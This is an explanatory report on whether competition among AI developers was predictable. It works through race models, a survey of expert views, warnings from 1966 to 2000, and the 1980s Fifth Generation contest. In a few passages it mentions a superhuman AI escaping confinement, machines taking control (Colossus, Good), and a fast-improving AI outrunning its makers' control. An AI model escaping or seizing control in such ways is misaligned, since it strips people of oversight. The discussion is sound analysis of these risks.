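# Was competition in AI development predictable, and what did it cost safety plans to ignore it?

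## What competition does to safety work, and what counts as predicting it

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and are known in the field as frontier developers. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some also aim to build superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all such work. Since about 2000, people worried about where this leads have proposed plans for building such systems safely. Many of these plans assume there will be time to test a system, hold it back, or finish the research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

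Rivals make that time expensive. Competitive dynamics is the usual name for the problem, and it means the way rivals' actual or expected moves change how fast and how carefully each developer or state builds AI. Whether anyone could have known beforehand how much this would matter is a historical question. These are the main developers and events:

- **2000:** Eliezer Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute, a non-profit.
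- **2010:** DeepMind starts in London. Google buys it in 2014.
- **December 2015:** OpenAI starts as a non-profit laboratory.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- **October 2022:** The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT. Google follows with its own in early 2023.
- **March 2023:** An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the largest models.
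- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, which comes close to the best American models.
- **September 2026:** Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development. Six American companies sign a voluntary White House accord on safety.

The day of the accord gives a fair picture of the current situation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that OpenAI presented a batch of more autonomous products the same day. In a leaked prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

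### Two firms and a prize

A safety tax is the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. Car makers bear a similar tax when they crash-test their cars, and nobody thinks this dooms the industry. A safety tax becomes a problem when there is also a large prize for being first.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) devise a small game that shows how. Each round, two firms choose between safe and unsafe development. Safe work moves a firm forward one step and unsafe work a step and a half. Unsafe work also earns more each round. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, each firm earns 1 per round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe firm earns 0.6. After about nine rounds, the firm in front takes a prize of 100, or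 the two split it if they are level. But a firm that has chosen unsafe development and then wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

Put the chance of that setback at 30 percent for a firm that always cuts corners, and suppose each firm picks one course and sticks to it. A firm can then expect the following:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is safe** | 59 | 5 |
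| **Firm is unsafe** | 85 | 48 |

Each firm does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. It expects 85 instead of 59 if the rival is safe, and 48 instead of 5 if the rival is unsafe. So both firms cut corners and expect 48 each, although both would prefer the 59 each would get if both were safe. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. Neither firm is reckless, and each would sign a contract binding both to safe work if someone could enforce it.

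The result depends heavily on the size of the risk. At 10 percent, two unsafe firms expect 61 each, slightly more than two safe ones, so both want to cut corners and there is no dilemma. At 60 percent, a firm facing a safe rival does better to be safe (59 against 49), but a firm facing an unsafe rival does better to be unsafe (27 against 5). Both firms may then stay safe or both may stay unsafe, depending on what each expects of the other. The prize leads both firms to an outcome neither wants, whatever they expect of each other, only when the risk is between roughly 13 and 51 percent.

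Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 people play the game at maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent. They had recorded a prediction that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. In a later analysis of the data, they found that players were more likely to cut corners when the opponent had just done so, and weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect. This fits the idea that rivals' moves matter more than the danger itself, but because the pattern was found after the planned test failed, a new experiment needs to confirm it before it can be treated as strong evidence.

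The game also understates the danger, because its setbacks hurt only the firm that took the risk, whereas the disasters people fear from AI would hurt everybody. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe this as a market failure, since a company has less reason to pay to prevent harm that falls on third parties, or that arrives late and is hard to trace. This is true even of a company with no rivals. Competition adds to the problem because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

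### Competition, races and races to the bottom

Ordinary market competition, in which firms try to win customers with better or cheaper products, can favour safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that rents out an AI model to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost when the model misbehaves, so they are willing to pay for extra safety training or do it themselves. The result depends on that assumption about who bears the cost. A bank has good reason to want a chatbot that quotes its interest rates correctly, but much less reason to pay for protection against a biological weapon that someone else might build with the same model.

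A race is a contest in which each party thinks being first matters so much that it gives up something else, such as safety, for speed. Economists have studied patent races since the late 1970s, so the basic mechanism was in the textbooks well before anyone drew up a plan for safe superintelligence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that those early models did not include the possibility that the research itself could cause a disaster for everyone. A mathematical model of an AI race added that possibility in 2013.

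An arms race is a contest between states over military strength, in which each side builds weapons because the other does and because it fears being weaker. It has no finish line or prize. Britain and Germany competed this way in building battleships before 1914. Writers often apply the term to AI companies, where it fits badly, and to the United States and China, where it fits in part, since much of what the two countries compete for is commercial.

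In a race to the bottom, each party lowers its precautions because the others have lowered theirs or because it expects them to. Countries can do this with tax rates or factory inspections without trying to be first at anything. A race to be first can also do damage without a race to the bottom.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that each put a fixed 5 percent of their computing power into safety research, whatever the others do. Competition still raises the risk, because safety knowledge builds up month by month and a laboratory in a hurry reaches each dangerous level of capability with less of it. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories get through it in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a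 common rule on research speed, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If every laboratory has to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research but they keep racing, the chance falls only to 54 percent.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the pull of the prize strong enough to reproduce the racing speed. The model is therefore not evidence that laboratories will race, but it can be used to estimate how much of the extra risk comes from the prize for being first and how much from each laboratory's tendency to count only its own share of the danger. Averaged over the two possible orders of removing these forces, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. On these numbers,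 a promise about safety spending without one about speed leaves most of the problem unsolved.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that the AI race was predictable may mean any of three things:

- **Rivalry:** several parties would try to build powerful AI at the same time.
- **Harm:** competing would make them less safe than they would otherwise have been.
- **Particulars:** who would compete, when, and by how much safety would suffer.

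Rivalry is easy to predict, because several parties nearly always want a valuable technology, and expecting it is not enough reason to abandon a plan. Nor does it follow that rivalry will harm safety work. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while knowledge of safety advances at a steady pace. Whenever AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm stops to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last. Selfish rivals can therefore restrain each other if they fear a bad enough disaster. However, the model assumes that firms know how large the danger is and can watch each other's progress, whereas real developers disagree about the danger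 and keep their best systems private. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a while, restraint became harder to sustain.

Most forecasts go wrong on the particulars, such as who competes and when, but planners can often do without them. If a plan needs one careful team to finish first, rivalry alone puts it in doubt, and it hardly matters whether the rival is Google or the Chinese state. A company that means to hold back a dangerous model needs to know whether others will hold back too, which is a question about the harm competition does. Only a plan that depends on a date, such as finishing alignment research before AGI arrives, needs the particulars as well.

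### How experts rate the danger now

The best recent survey of expert opinion does not fully separate these claims. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Of the 272 AI experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts judged 24 risks for the five years to 2030 by spreading 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, so it covers events far short of human extinction.

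Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, experts gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). If companies and governments take pragmatic and cost-effective measures, that estimate falls to about 7 percent, one of the largest drops in the study. Five other risks stay above 10 percent under those measures.

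One panellist helped to explain the optimism by suggesting that developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company and police one another through it, but was less sure about rivalry between countries. Another expected firms to release models they privately knew to be harmful, as car and chemical makers have done with their products. Saeri and colleagues warn that the fall may only reflect that a high number has further to drop.

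There are better reasons for caution. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and just 68 rated this one. People who specialise in AI risk and volunteer for surveys about it are probably more worried than most. When the whole panel picked its top three concerns, competitive dynamics did not rank in the top five. The most important reason is that Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as competition in an AI "race" that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the question already included the harm. The panel estimated how bad such a race would be, but nobody asked them whether competition has to take that form.

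### What counts as a prediction

The panel also answered in 2025, when the race was already under way, so its ratings don't show what was foreseeable in 2000 or 2015. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable after it has happened. They find that people who know how something ended overestimate the odds they would have given that outcome beforehand, and misremember what they used to believe.

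Hindsight can badly distort an inquiry like this one. Anyone who searches thirty years of writing on AI for the word "race" will find it, and will be tempted to read a vague remark as a specific prediction. The planners then look foolish for ignoring what was only one opinion among many. Hindsight also makes competition look like the cause of everything that went wrong, when a laboratory may have dropped a precaution because it was costly or did not work.

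Four tests help establish whether someone predicted competition in AI development. First, the forecaster must have written the prediction down before the event, which rules out later memoirs and interviews. Second, the prediction must be specific enough to be wrong. "Competition will matter" is almost impossible to disprove, but Vernor Vinge's 1993 warning that a ban would merely hand the technology to somebody else would be wrong if a ban held. Third, the mechanism it describes must be one that later operated. A writer who expected armies to race for robot soldiers, and then saw companies race for subscribers, was right about rivalry mostly by luck. Fourth, the prediction must not be one lucky success among many failed forecasts, and checking this requires counting the races that people forecast but that never happened.

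A warning that passes all four tests shows that somebody predicted the outcome. The outcome was predictable to the planners only if the warning was also available to them and their reasons for setting it aside were poor by the standards of the time.

### What ignoring competition can cost

The most obvious harm from ignoring competition is that a safety plan fails because it needed a lead or a monopoly that the planners never had. Lost time is harder to measure. The years that able people spent on such a plan count as lost only to the extent that they would otherwise have done something more useful, which is always partly a guess. A plan can also make a race worse by adding another competitor or by persuading others that the prize is real and close.

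The opposite mistake is to assume a race when there is none. A developer or state that does this gives up precautions needlessly and may bring about the race it feared. In the two-firm game at 60 percent risk, and in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, either restraint or racing can last, and a firm that is sure its rival will race does best to race too. This error is much harder to spot afterwards than a failed plan, because the resulting race makes the assumption appear correct.

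## Warnings from 1966 to 2000, and the AI race of the 1980s

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good explained how machines might come to surpass people, but he did not discuss who would build them. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would probably happen within the twentieth century. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

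In 1970 Good called for an association to study the subject and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger. Luke Muehlhauser compiled it under the screen name lukeprog while running the Singularity Institute. A ten-year schedule for discussion makes sense if developers are not in a hurry. Good later took competition into account, writing in a 1998 autobiographical note that because of international competition, people could not prevent the machines from taking over. But the note only became public when James Barrat quoted it in *Our Final Invention* in 2013, too late for anyone making plans in 2000 to use it.

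### Cade, Jones and Moravec

Other writers had considered rivals much earlier. Maxwell Cade, a British scientist, argued in 1966 that political leaders would slowly realise that a machine with superhuman thinking ability was possible. Building one would take a major national effort, and a nation that had paid for it would want to use it for major policy decisions. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, Cade saw an "awful dilemma" here, because a nation that restricted the machine's information would get worse decisions, while one that did not would in effect surrender control of the country. Yet Cade thought any major nation under such an intelligence would quickly rise to world domination, which guaranteed that somebody would build one, if not in the West then in a country more used to dictatorship. Other nations would then have to hand control to machines of their own or accept foreign rule.

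Cade's dilemma is a safety tax, though Cade didn't use the term, since the precaution of limiting information leads to worse decisions. It is weaker as a forecast, because "sooner or later" has no deadline and cannot turn out wrong. Cade also expected governments to hand their policy to a machine, which is very different from companies competing to sell one.

The novelist Dennis Feltham Jones published *Colossus* in the same year. The United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and learns only afterwards, from the computer, that the Soviet Union has built one too. The two machines join forces and rule the world. lukeprog describes the novel as the story of an American and Soviet arms race for superintelligent computers, which makes it sound closer to later events than it is. Jones foresaw rivalry between states, but fear of coming second does not make either government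 hurry, and the disaster comes from trusting a machine with the missiles.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the argument an economic form in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, asked why anyone should rush towards them, and answered that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". Part of his reason was that a bigger and more competent culture has a better chance against a deadly virus or an asteroid. He also argued that societies compete much as organisms do, and that a country which alone stopped developing technology would lose to hostile armies or to its trading partners. This is an argument against unilateral restraint, or holding back without assurance that others will too. Moravec used it as a reason to go ahead, and he was fairly optimistic about the outcome.

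### Vinge's two predictions

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the most precise of the early warnings at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's definition and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His essay makes two different claims about competition.

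Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it. He thought the advantage from every advance in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", was too tempting for everyone to resist, so banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

The other, which Vinge put in brackets, is about design. He had just rejected locking a superhuman machine away, because he thought something thinking a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out. The alternative was to build rules into its mind, but he thought any rules strict enough to work would also make the machine clearly less able than one without them, "so human competition would favor the development of the more dangerous models".

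No major government has banned the development of advanced AI, so after 33 years nobody has tested the claim about bans. The claim about design would be wrong if safer machines also sold better, and in a limited way this has happened. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained to follow instructions over those of a model about a hundred times larger without that training. Making a system do what its user wants is a safety measure customers will pay for. Vinge, however, was writing about rules strict enough to control a machine smarter than people. Nobody has built a machine with such rules, so nobody knows how much of a competitive disadvantage they would be.

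Vinge thought people could still influence how the change began, and suggested putting more effort into networks and interfaces that make people more capable. In slides for a talk twelve years later, Vinge (2005) still saw very good arguments that banning research was futile. By then he also distinguished a slow transition, which he was hopeful about, from one that might take less than 100 hours. He gave "the chaotic climax of a military arms race" as one way the fast one could happen.

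### Joy's case for giving the technology up

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) focused on companies, whereas Cade and Jones had written about states. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the large computer maker Sun Microsystems, began to worry in 1998 after a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He also read Moravec's later book *Robot*, which describes robot industries bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until human beings can no longer afford to live, unless governments tax the robots' work to support them. Moravec was describing competition among robots once they exist, but Joy was more worried about the people building them.

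In his *Wired* essay, Joy argued that governments had developed the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, while companies were now developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) for profit and under competitive pressure. He thought an arms race over these technologies was perhaps the greatest risk, because such a race is very hard to end once it begins. He was right that companies would lead. He was wrong, at least about AI, in another of his main claims, that individuals or small groups would be able to do this work without large facilities. The most capable AI models are now produced in data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts.

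Joy's remedy was relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies. He saw that compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can easily tell a nuclear test from ordinary business, but the same laboratory and software can serve a permitted project or a forbidden one. Companies would have to open their work to inspection, which conflicts with keeping trade secrets. He wanted new legal protection for intellectual property to make inspection acceptable to companies, and a code of conduct under which scientists would report violations even if they suffered for it.

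Two of the people who had alarmed him disagreed. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that these developments were inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Moravec replied in *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, a discussion at Stanford University that spring, and put the chance of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero". He argued that a company that makes one process slightly better grows at another's expense, and recalled the slogan that American manufacturers had used when Japan was beating them in the 1980s, "automate, emigrate, or evaporate". In his account, the technology advances even if no firm tries to be first, because each firm has to avoid being worse than its competitors that year.

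### The argument they shared

Cade, Moravec, Vinge and Joy disagreed about what to do, but much the same reasoning runs through all four. It has four premises:

1. Very capable AI gives whoever has it a large advantage.
2. Several parties are able to build it.
3. No agreement that anyone can enforce stops them.
4. Caution costs time, money or performance.

If all of these are true, a careful developer can expect to fall behind a careless one, and some developers will take less care than they would without competitors.

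| | Advantage | Who competes | Why agreement fails | What caution costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cade, 1966** | World domination | Nations | Assumed | Worse decisions by the machine |
| **Moravec, 1988** | Survival of a culture | Societies and firms | Assumed | Military or economic defeat |
| **Vinge, 1993** | Economic, military, artistic | Anyone outside a ban | Temptation too strong | An inferior machine |
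| **Joy, 2000** | Enormous profits | Companies, perhaps states | Hard to verify, but possible | Lost profits and trade secrets |

The four writers' warnings were only partly independent. Vinge cited Moravec's work, and Joy had read Moravec and talked to Kurzweil. Cade wrote long before any of them, so the argument probably has two or three separate origins. Those separate origins still give it some support, because people who reach a conclusion separately are less likely to share a mistake. The reasoning was also easy to find. *Wired* was one of the most widely read technology magazines in the world when it printed Joy's essay, and Vinge's paper had circulated since 1993 among the people most interested in superintelligence.

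The argument is valid, so anyone who rejected it in 2000 had to deny a premise, and there is some historical support for doing that.

### Technologies that people held back

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results would be dangerous. Laboratories complied, and Berg and his colleagues also stopped, even though they were competing for discoveries and prizes. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on rules, and the American government issued formal guidelines in 1976.

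The case is less encouraging for AI than it first looks, because the moratorium held while an agreement was easy to enforce and the commercial advantage was still small. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of the American ones depended on the same government funder, which could cut them off. The pause was also short. Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, started in 1976, and over the next few years officials relaxed most of the guidelines as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

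Human cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, and there is still no confirmed case. The premise about advantage fails here because a clone starts life as a baby, so any advantage a country might gain from one would take twenty years to arrive.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, drew on both cases in a 2022 essay, *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, to argue against people who thought restraint was impossible because AI is valuable. Her list of technologies that people have held back or barely pursued also includes nuclear power, geoengineering and human genetic modification. The last is her best example, because it could make a country more competitive, yet countries leave it alone though no treaty compels them to. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited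 the genes of babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

Grace also questioned whether racing is rational even for someone who expects others to race. If a superintelligent machine would probably kill everyone, including its builders, they gain nothing by finishing first. This is a good reply to the premise about advantage, but, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it restrains only developers who believe in the danger, and the least worried developer is the most likely to go ahead.

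The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention followed. Joy called this a "shining example" of relinquishment. It was an odd choice, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history, as Boris Yeltsin had admitted in 1992, eight years before Joy wrote. Vinge's pessimism about whether others would stop fits this case better than Joy's hope does. But American restraint lasted despite Soviet cheating because the United States lost very little by stopping. It still had nuclear weapons, and germs are hard to use in war.

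People do hold technologies back, usually when at least one of the four premises is missing. AI in 2000 looked likely to satisfy all of them if it ever worked. It promised money within months of success, many countries had the researchers, and Joy had explained why inspection would be difficult. A planner could reasonably have hoped to change one of these conditions, for example by arranging an agreement. The examples give much less support to a plan that assumed nobody else would be trying to build AI.

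### Were electricity and cars races?

Most technologies have reached the market without anyone holding them back and without a real race. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison got rich from it, but his descendants gained no lasting dominance, and every developed country has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, and Toyota and Tesla still did well later. Computers followed the same pattern. Each technology developed through a long series of small improvements, which late countries could copy.

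Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI is usually closer to the stealth bomber. A country two years behind has somewhat worse AI, which is a disadvantage but not a catastrophe. He allows one exception, a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or months inside one project. A six-month lead could then be decisive. Shulman (2011) had made the same point about a state that launched an "AI Manhattan Project" to gain a short lead. But Alexander adds that a machine improving that quickly would leave its makers no time to correct it, so the winner would probably lose control of it anyway. In his view, people who dismiss the danger of AI while insisting on beating China are being inconsistent.

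This is a strong objection to treating the AI race as inevitable, and it bears on the early warnings. Cade and Vinge expected AI to give a decisive advantage. Moravec expected robots to improve gradually over thirty or forty years, so he had no reason to predict a race in this sense, and he did not really predict one.

Alexander's examples do not show that competition is harmless when nobody can win outright. American car makers were competing only for sales, yet they left seat belts out of most of their cars until the 1960s. Alexander also judges races by what was actually at stake, but developers act on what they believe is at stake, which for a company can be its survival. A laboratory that expects to lose its investors if it falls six months behind will hurry, even if the balance of power between countries never changes.

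The race for the atomic bomb is an example of racing against a rival who was further behind than believed. The American effort began out of fear of a German bomb, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near one. Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, and almost nobody else did. Competition cannot explain why the project continued after that. Joy found it striking that the work went on so naturally after Germany surrendered, and attributed this mostly to momentum, as the first test was nearly ready.

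### The contest of the 1980s

Governments had already come to believe in AI once, so predicting how they would behave if it happened again did not require comparisons with bombs and cars. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented its plan for a "fifth generation" of computers at a conference in Tokyo. These computers would carry out many steps at once, rather than one at a time as ordinary computers did, and draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. The planners hoped the machines would eventually understand speech and writing. Japan already dominated consumer electronics, and other governments took the plan very seriously.

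| Programme | Main period | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan:** Fifth Generation | 1982–1992 | $400 million |
| **United States:** Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| **Britain:** Alvey Programme | 1983–1987 | £350 million, of which £200 million was public money |
| **European Community:** ESPRIT | 1984–1988 (first phase) | 1.5 billion European currency units, half from industry |

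These budgets are not strictly comparable because Alvey and ESPRIT covered microelectronics and other computing as well as AI. But the responses came quickly, and each was at least partly a reply to Japan. Fear of a foreign rival also led competing American computer companies to set up a joint research consortium in Texas, and in 1984 Congress eased competition law to encourage such ventures.

The loudest American warning came from *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They called for an American project on the scale of the moon landing, and warned of "the end, the wimpish end, of the American century" if it did not happen. McCorduck's memoir of her life among AI researchers, *This Could Be Important* (2019), has a chapter called "Japan Wakes the World Up to AI".

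Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a scathing review of their book in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He noted that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. The book quotes a Pentagon official who offered to fund an American project if someone could think of a good defence application, and then promises other compelling reasons for the project. Weizenbaum found only military ones in the remaining forty pages. He asked whether there were "really no choices other than that 'we' win or lose". He also forecast that Japan would produce impressive machines over the next ten years, "but nothing radically in advance of American designs".

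The Strategic Computing Initiative came out in the same month. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, planned to spend $600 million on it in the first five years. It wanted a self-driving vehicle for the army, an automated assistant for air force pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. In their 2002 history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman show that DARPA's managers had their own reasons for wanting it, and that the Japanese threat helped them sell it to Congress. This makes it hard to say how much of the spending was due to competition.

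Some computer scientists objected to the programme on safety grounds. In 1984, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that researchers in California had started in the early 1980s, published a critique by Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman. They argued that AI systems fail in situations their designers did not anticipate, that war consists largely of such situations, and that nobody could test a battle-management system realistically without having a war. They worried most about nuclear weapons. DARPA's plan had noted that missile defence might leave so little time that commanders would have to rely almost completely on automated systems. The critique warned that as each side built faster weapons, the other would come under pressure to take people out of the decision, and the chance of accidental war would grow.

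This is a clear account of how competition can weaken a precaution, in this case human judgement, and it predates every plan for safe superintelligence. It was never really tested, because the technology disappointed, as Weizenbaum had forecast. Programs that stored the knowledge of human experts were expensive to maintain and made foolish mistakes outside their narrow subjects. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, as ordinary machines became faster and cheaper. In the same year Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, sharply cut funding for AI, and DARPA soon gave up its self-driving vehicle. Japan ended its main project in 1992 and offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, but few people took it.

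This contest ended without a negotiated agreement. Governments entered it when they came to believe that AI would soon matter to trade and war and that a particular rival was ahead, and they left when they stopped believing that AI would matter soon. They did not need a machine that could do what its promoters described in order to compete. This is good evidence for the warnings of Cade and Vinge, since several governments had committed large sums within about three years of a single announcement. It is also a reason to distrust people who announce races. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were wrong about Japan, and if the American government had followed their advice in full, it would have spent far more on a payoff that did not exist.

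By 2000 no government was running a crash programme in AI, and many researchers avoided the term when they asked for money. Somebody who began a project for safe superintelligence that year had hardly anyone to race. But they could have learned from the 1980s that competition was likely to return once enough people with money thought the technology was about to work.

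## The 2013 mathematical model of an AI race and its later tests

The early warnings left open how much safety competing developers would give up, and whether under some conditions they would give up none. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) answered both questions for a hypothetical race simple enough to solve on paper. They worked out what would happen to safety if several teams raced, without forecasting that any would. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that Nick Bostrom directed, published their model in October 2013, two years before OpenAI began.

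### A race on paper

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ with all values equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

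The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If µ is 10, that closes only a tenth of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, so dropping precautions seldom changes who wins. If µ is 0.5 and the strongest possible team takes every precaution, the weakest possible team can overtake it by giving up slightly more than half its precautions.

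A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium. They imagine each team cutting its precautions slightly, then slightly more as the others do the same, until no team gains from another cut. They don't assume that real teams solve equations to get there.

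### How much safety the teams give up

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is somewhat realistic, since a developer in 2013 knew its budget and staff but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, s. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, while the others keep theirs at s.

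1. **More wins.** The team's score rises by ε. This changes the result only if the team was less than ε behind its best rival, which has a probability of ε/µ however many teams there are.
2. **What a win is worth.** Winning is worth s to the team, because its AI is safe with probability s. Losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the extra wins are worth ε × se/µ.
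3. **What the cut costs.** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is ε/n.
4. **Balance.** If the gain were larger than the cost, the team would keep cutting. If it were smaller, the team would put some precautions back. So in equilibrium se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

This holds when µ is less than en. When µ is en or more, a team loses at least as much as it gains from even the first cut in safety, so every team chooses s = 1 and there is no disaster.

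Adding teams lowers safety because a team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness. Yet cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

When each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', weak teams cut safety the most. A weak team wins only when all the others are weaker, so it rarely suffers from its own carelessness. The equilibrium safety level is s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams and an enmity of 1, a team of capability 1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team of capability 2 chooses 0.4.

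If everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it must cut safety enough that the runner-up doesn't try to overtake it. Suppose the leader has safety level s and a capability lead of Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes winning worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can't be any safer than that without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. A leader with a small lead must therefore take large risks.

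| What teams know | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| **Own capability** | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| **Every capability** | Δ/e (leading team) | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

The formula for teams that know only their own capability applies when µ is below en − e + 1. When µ is above that value, the chance of disaster is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ]. In the formula for teams that know every team's capability, the last term drops out when µ is below e.

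### A worked example

With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster, in percent:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.1** | 0 | 10 | 5 |
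| **Five teams, enmity 0.1** | 0 | 3 | 12 |

At enmity 1, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's take every precaution. If each learns its own capability, the chance of disaster becomes 1/3, and if each also learns the other's, it rises to 5/12. Throughout the model, teams are safest when they know no one's capability. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a harm caused by spreading true information.

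Lower enmity always reduces the danger, but when enmity is low, more information and more teams can reduce it too. At enmity 0.1, two teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than two that each know only their own. And when teams know only their own capability, five are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five is rarely weak.

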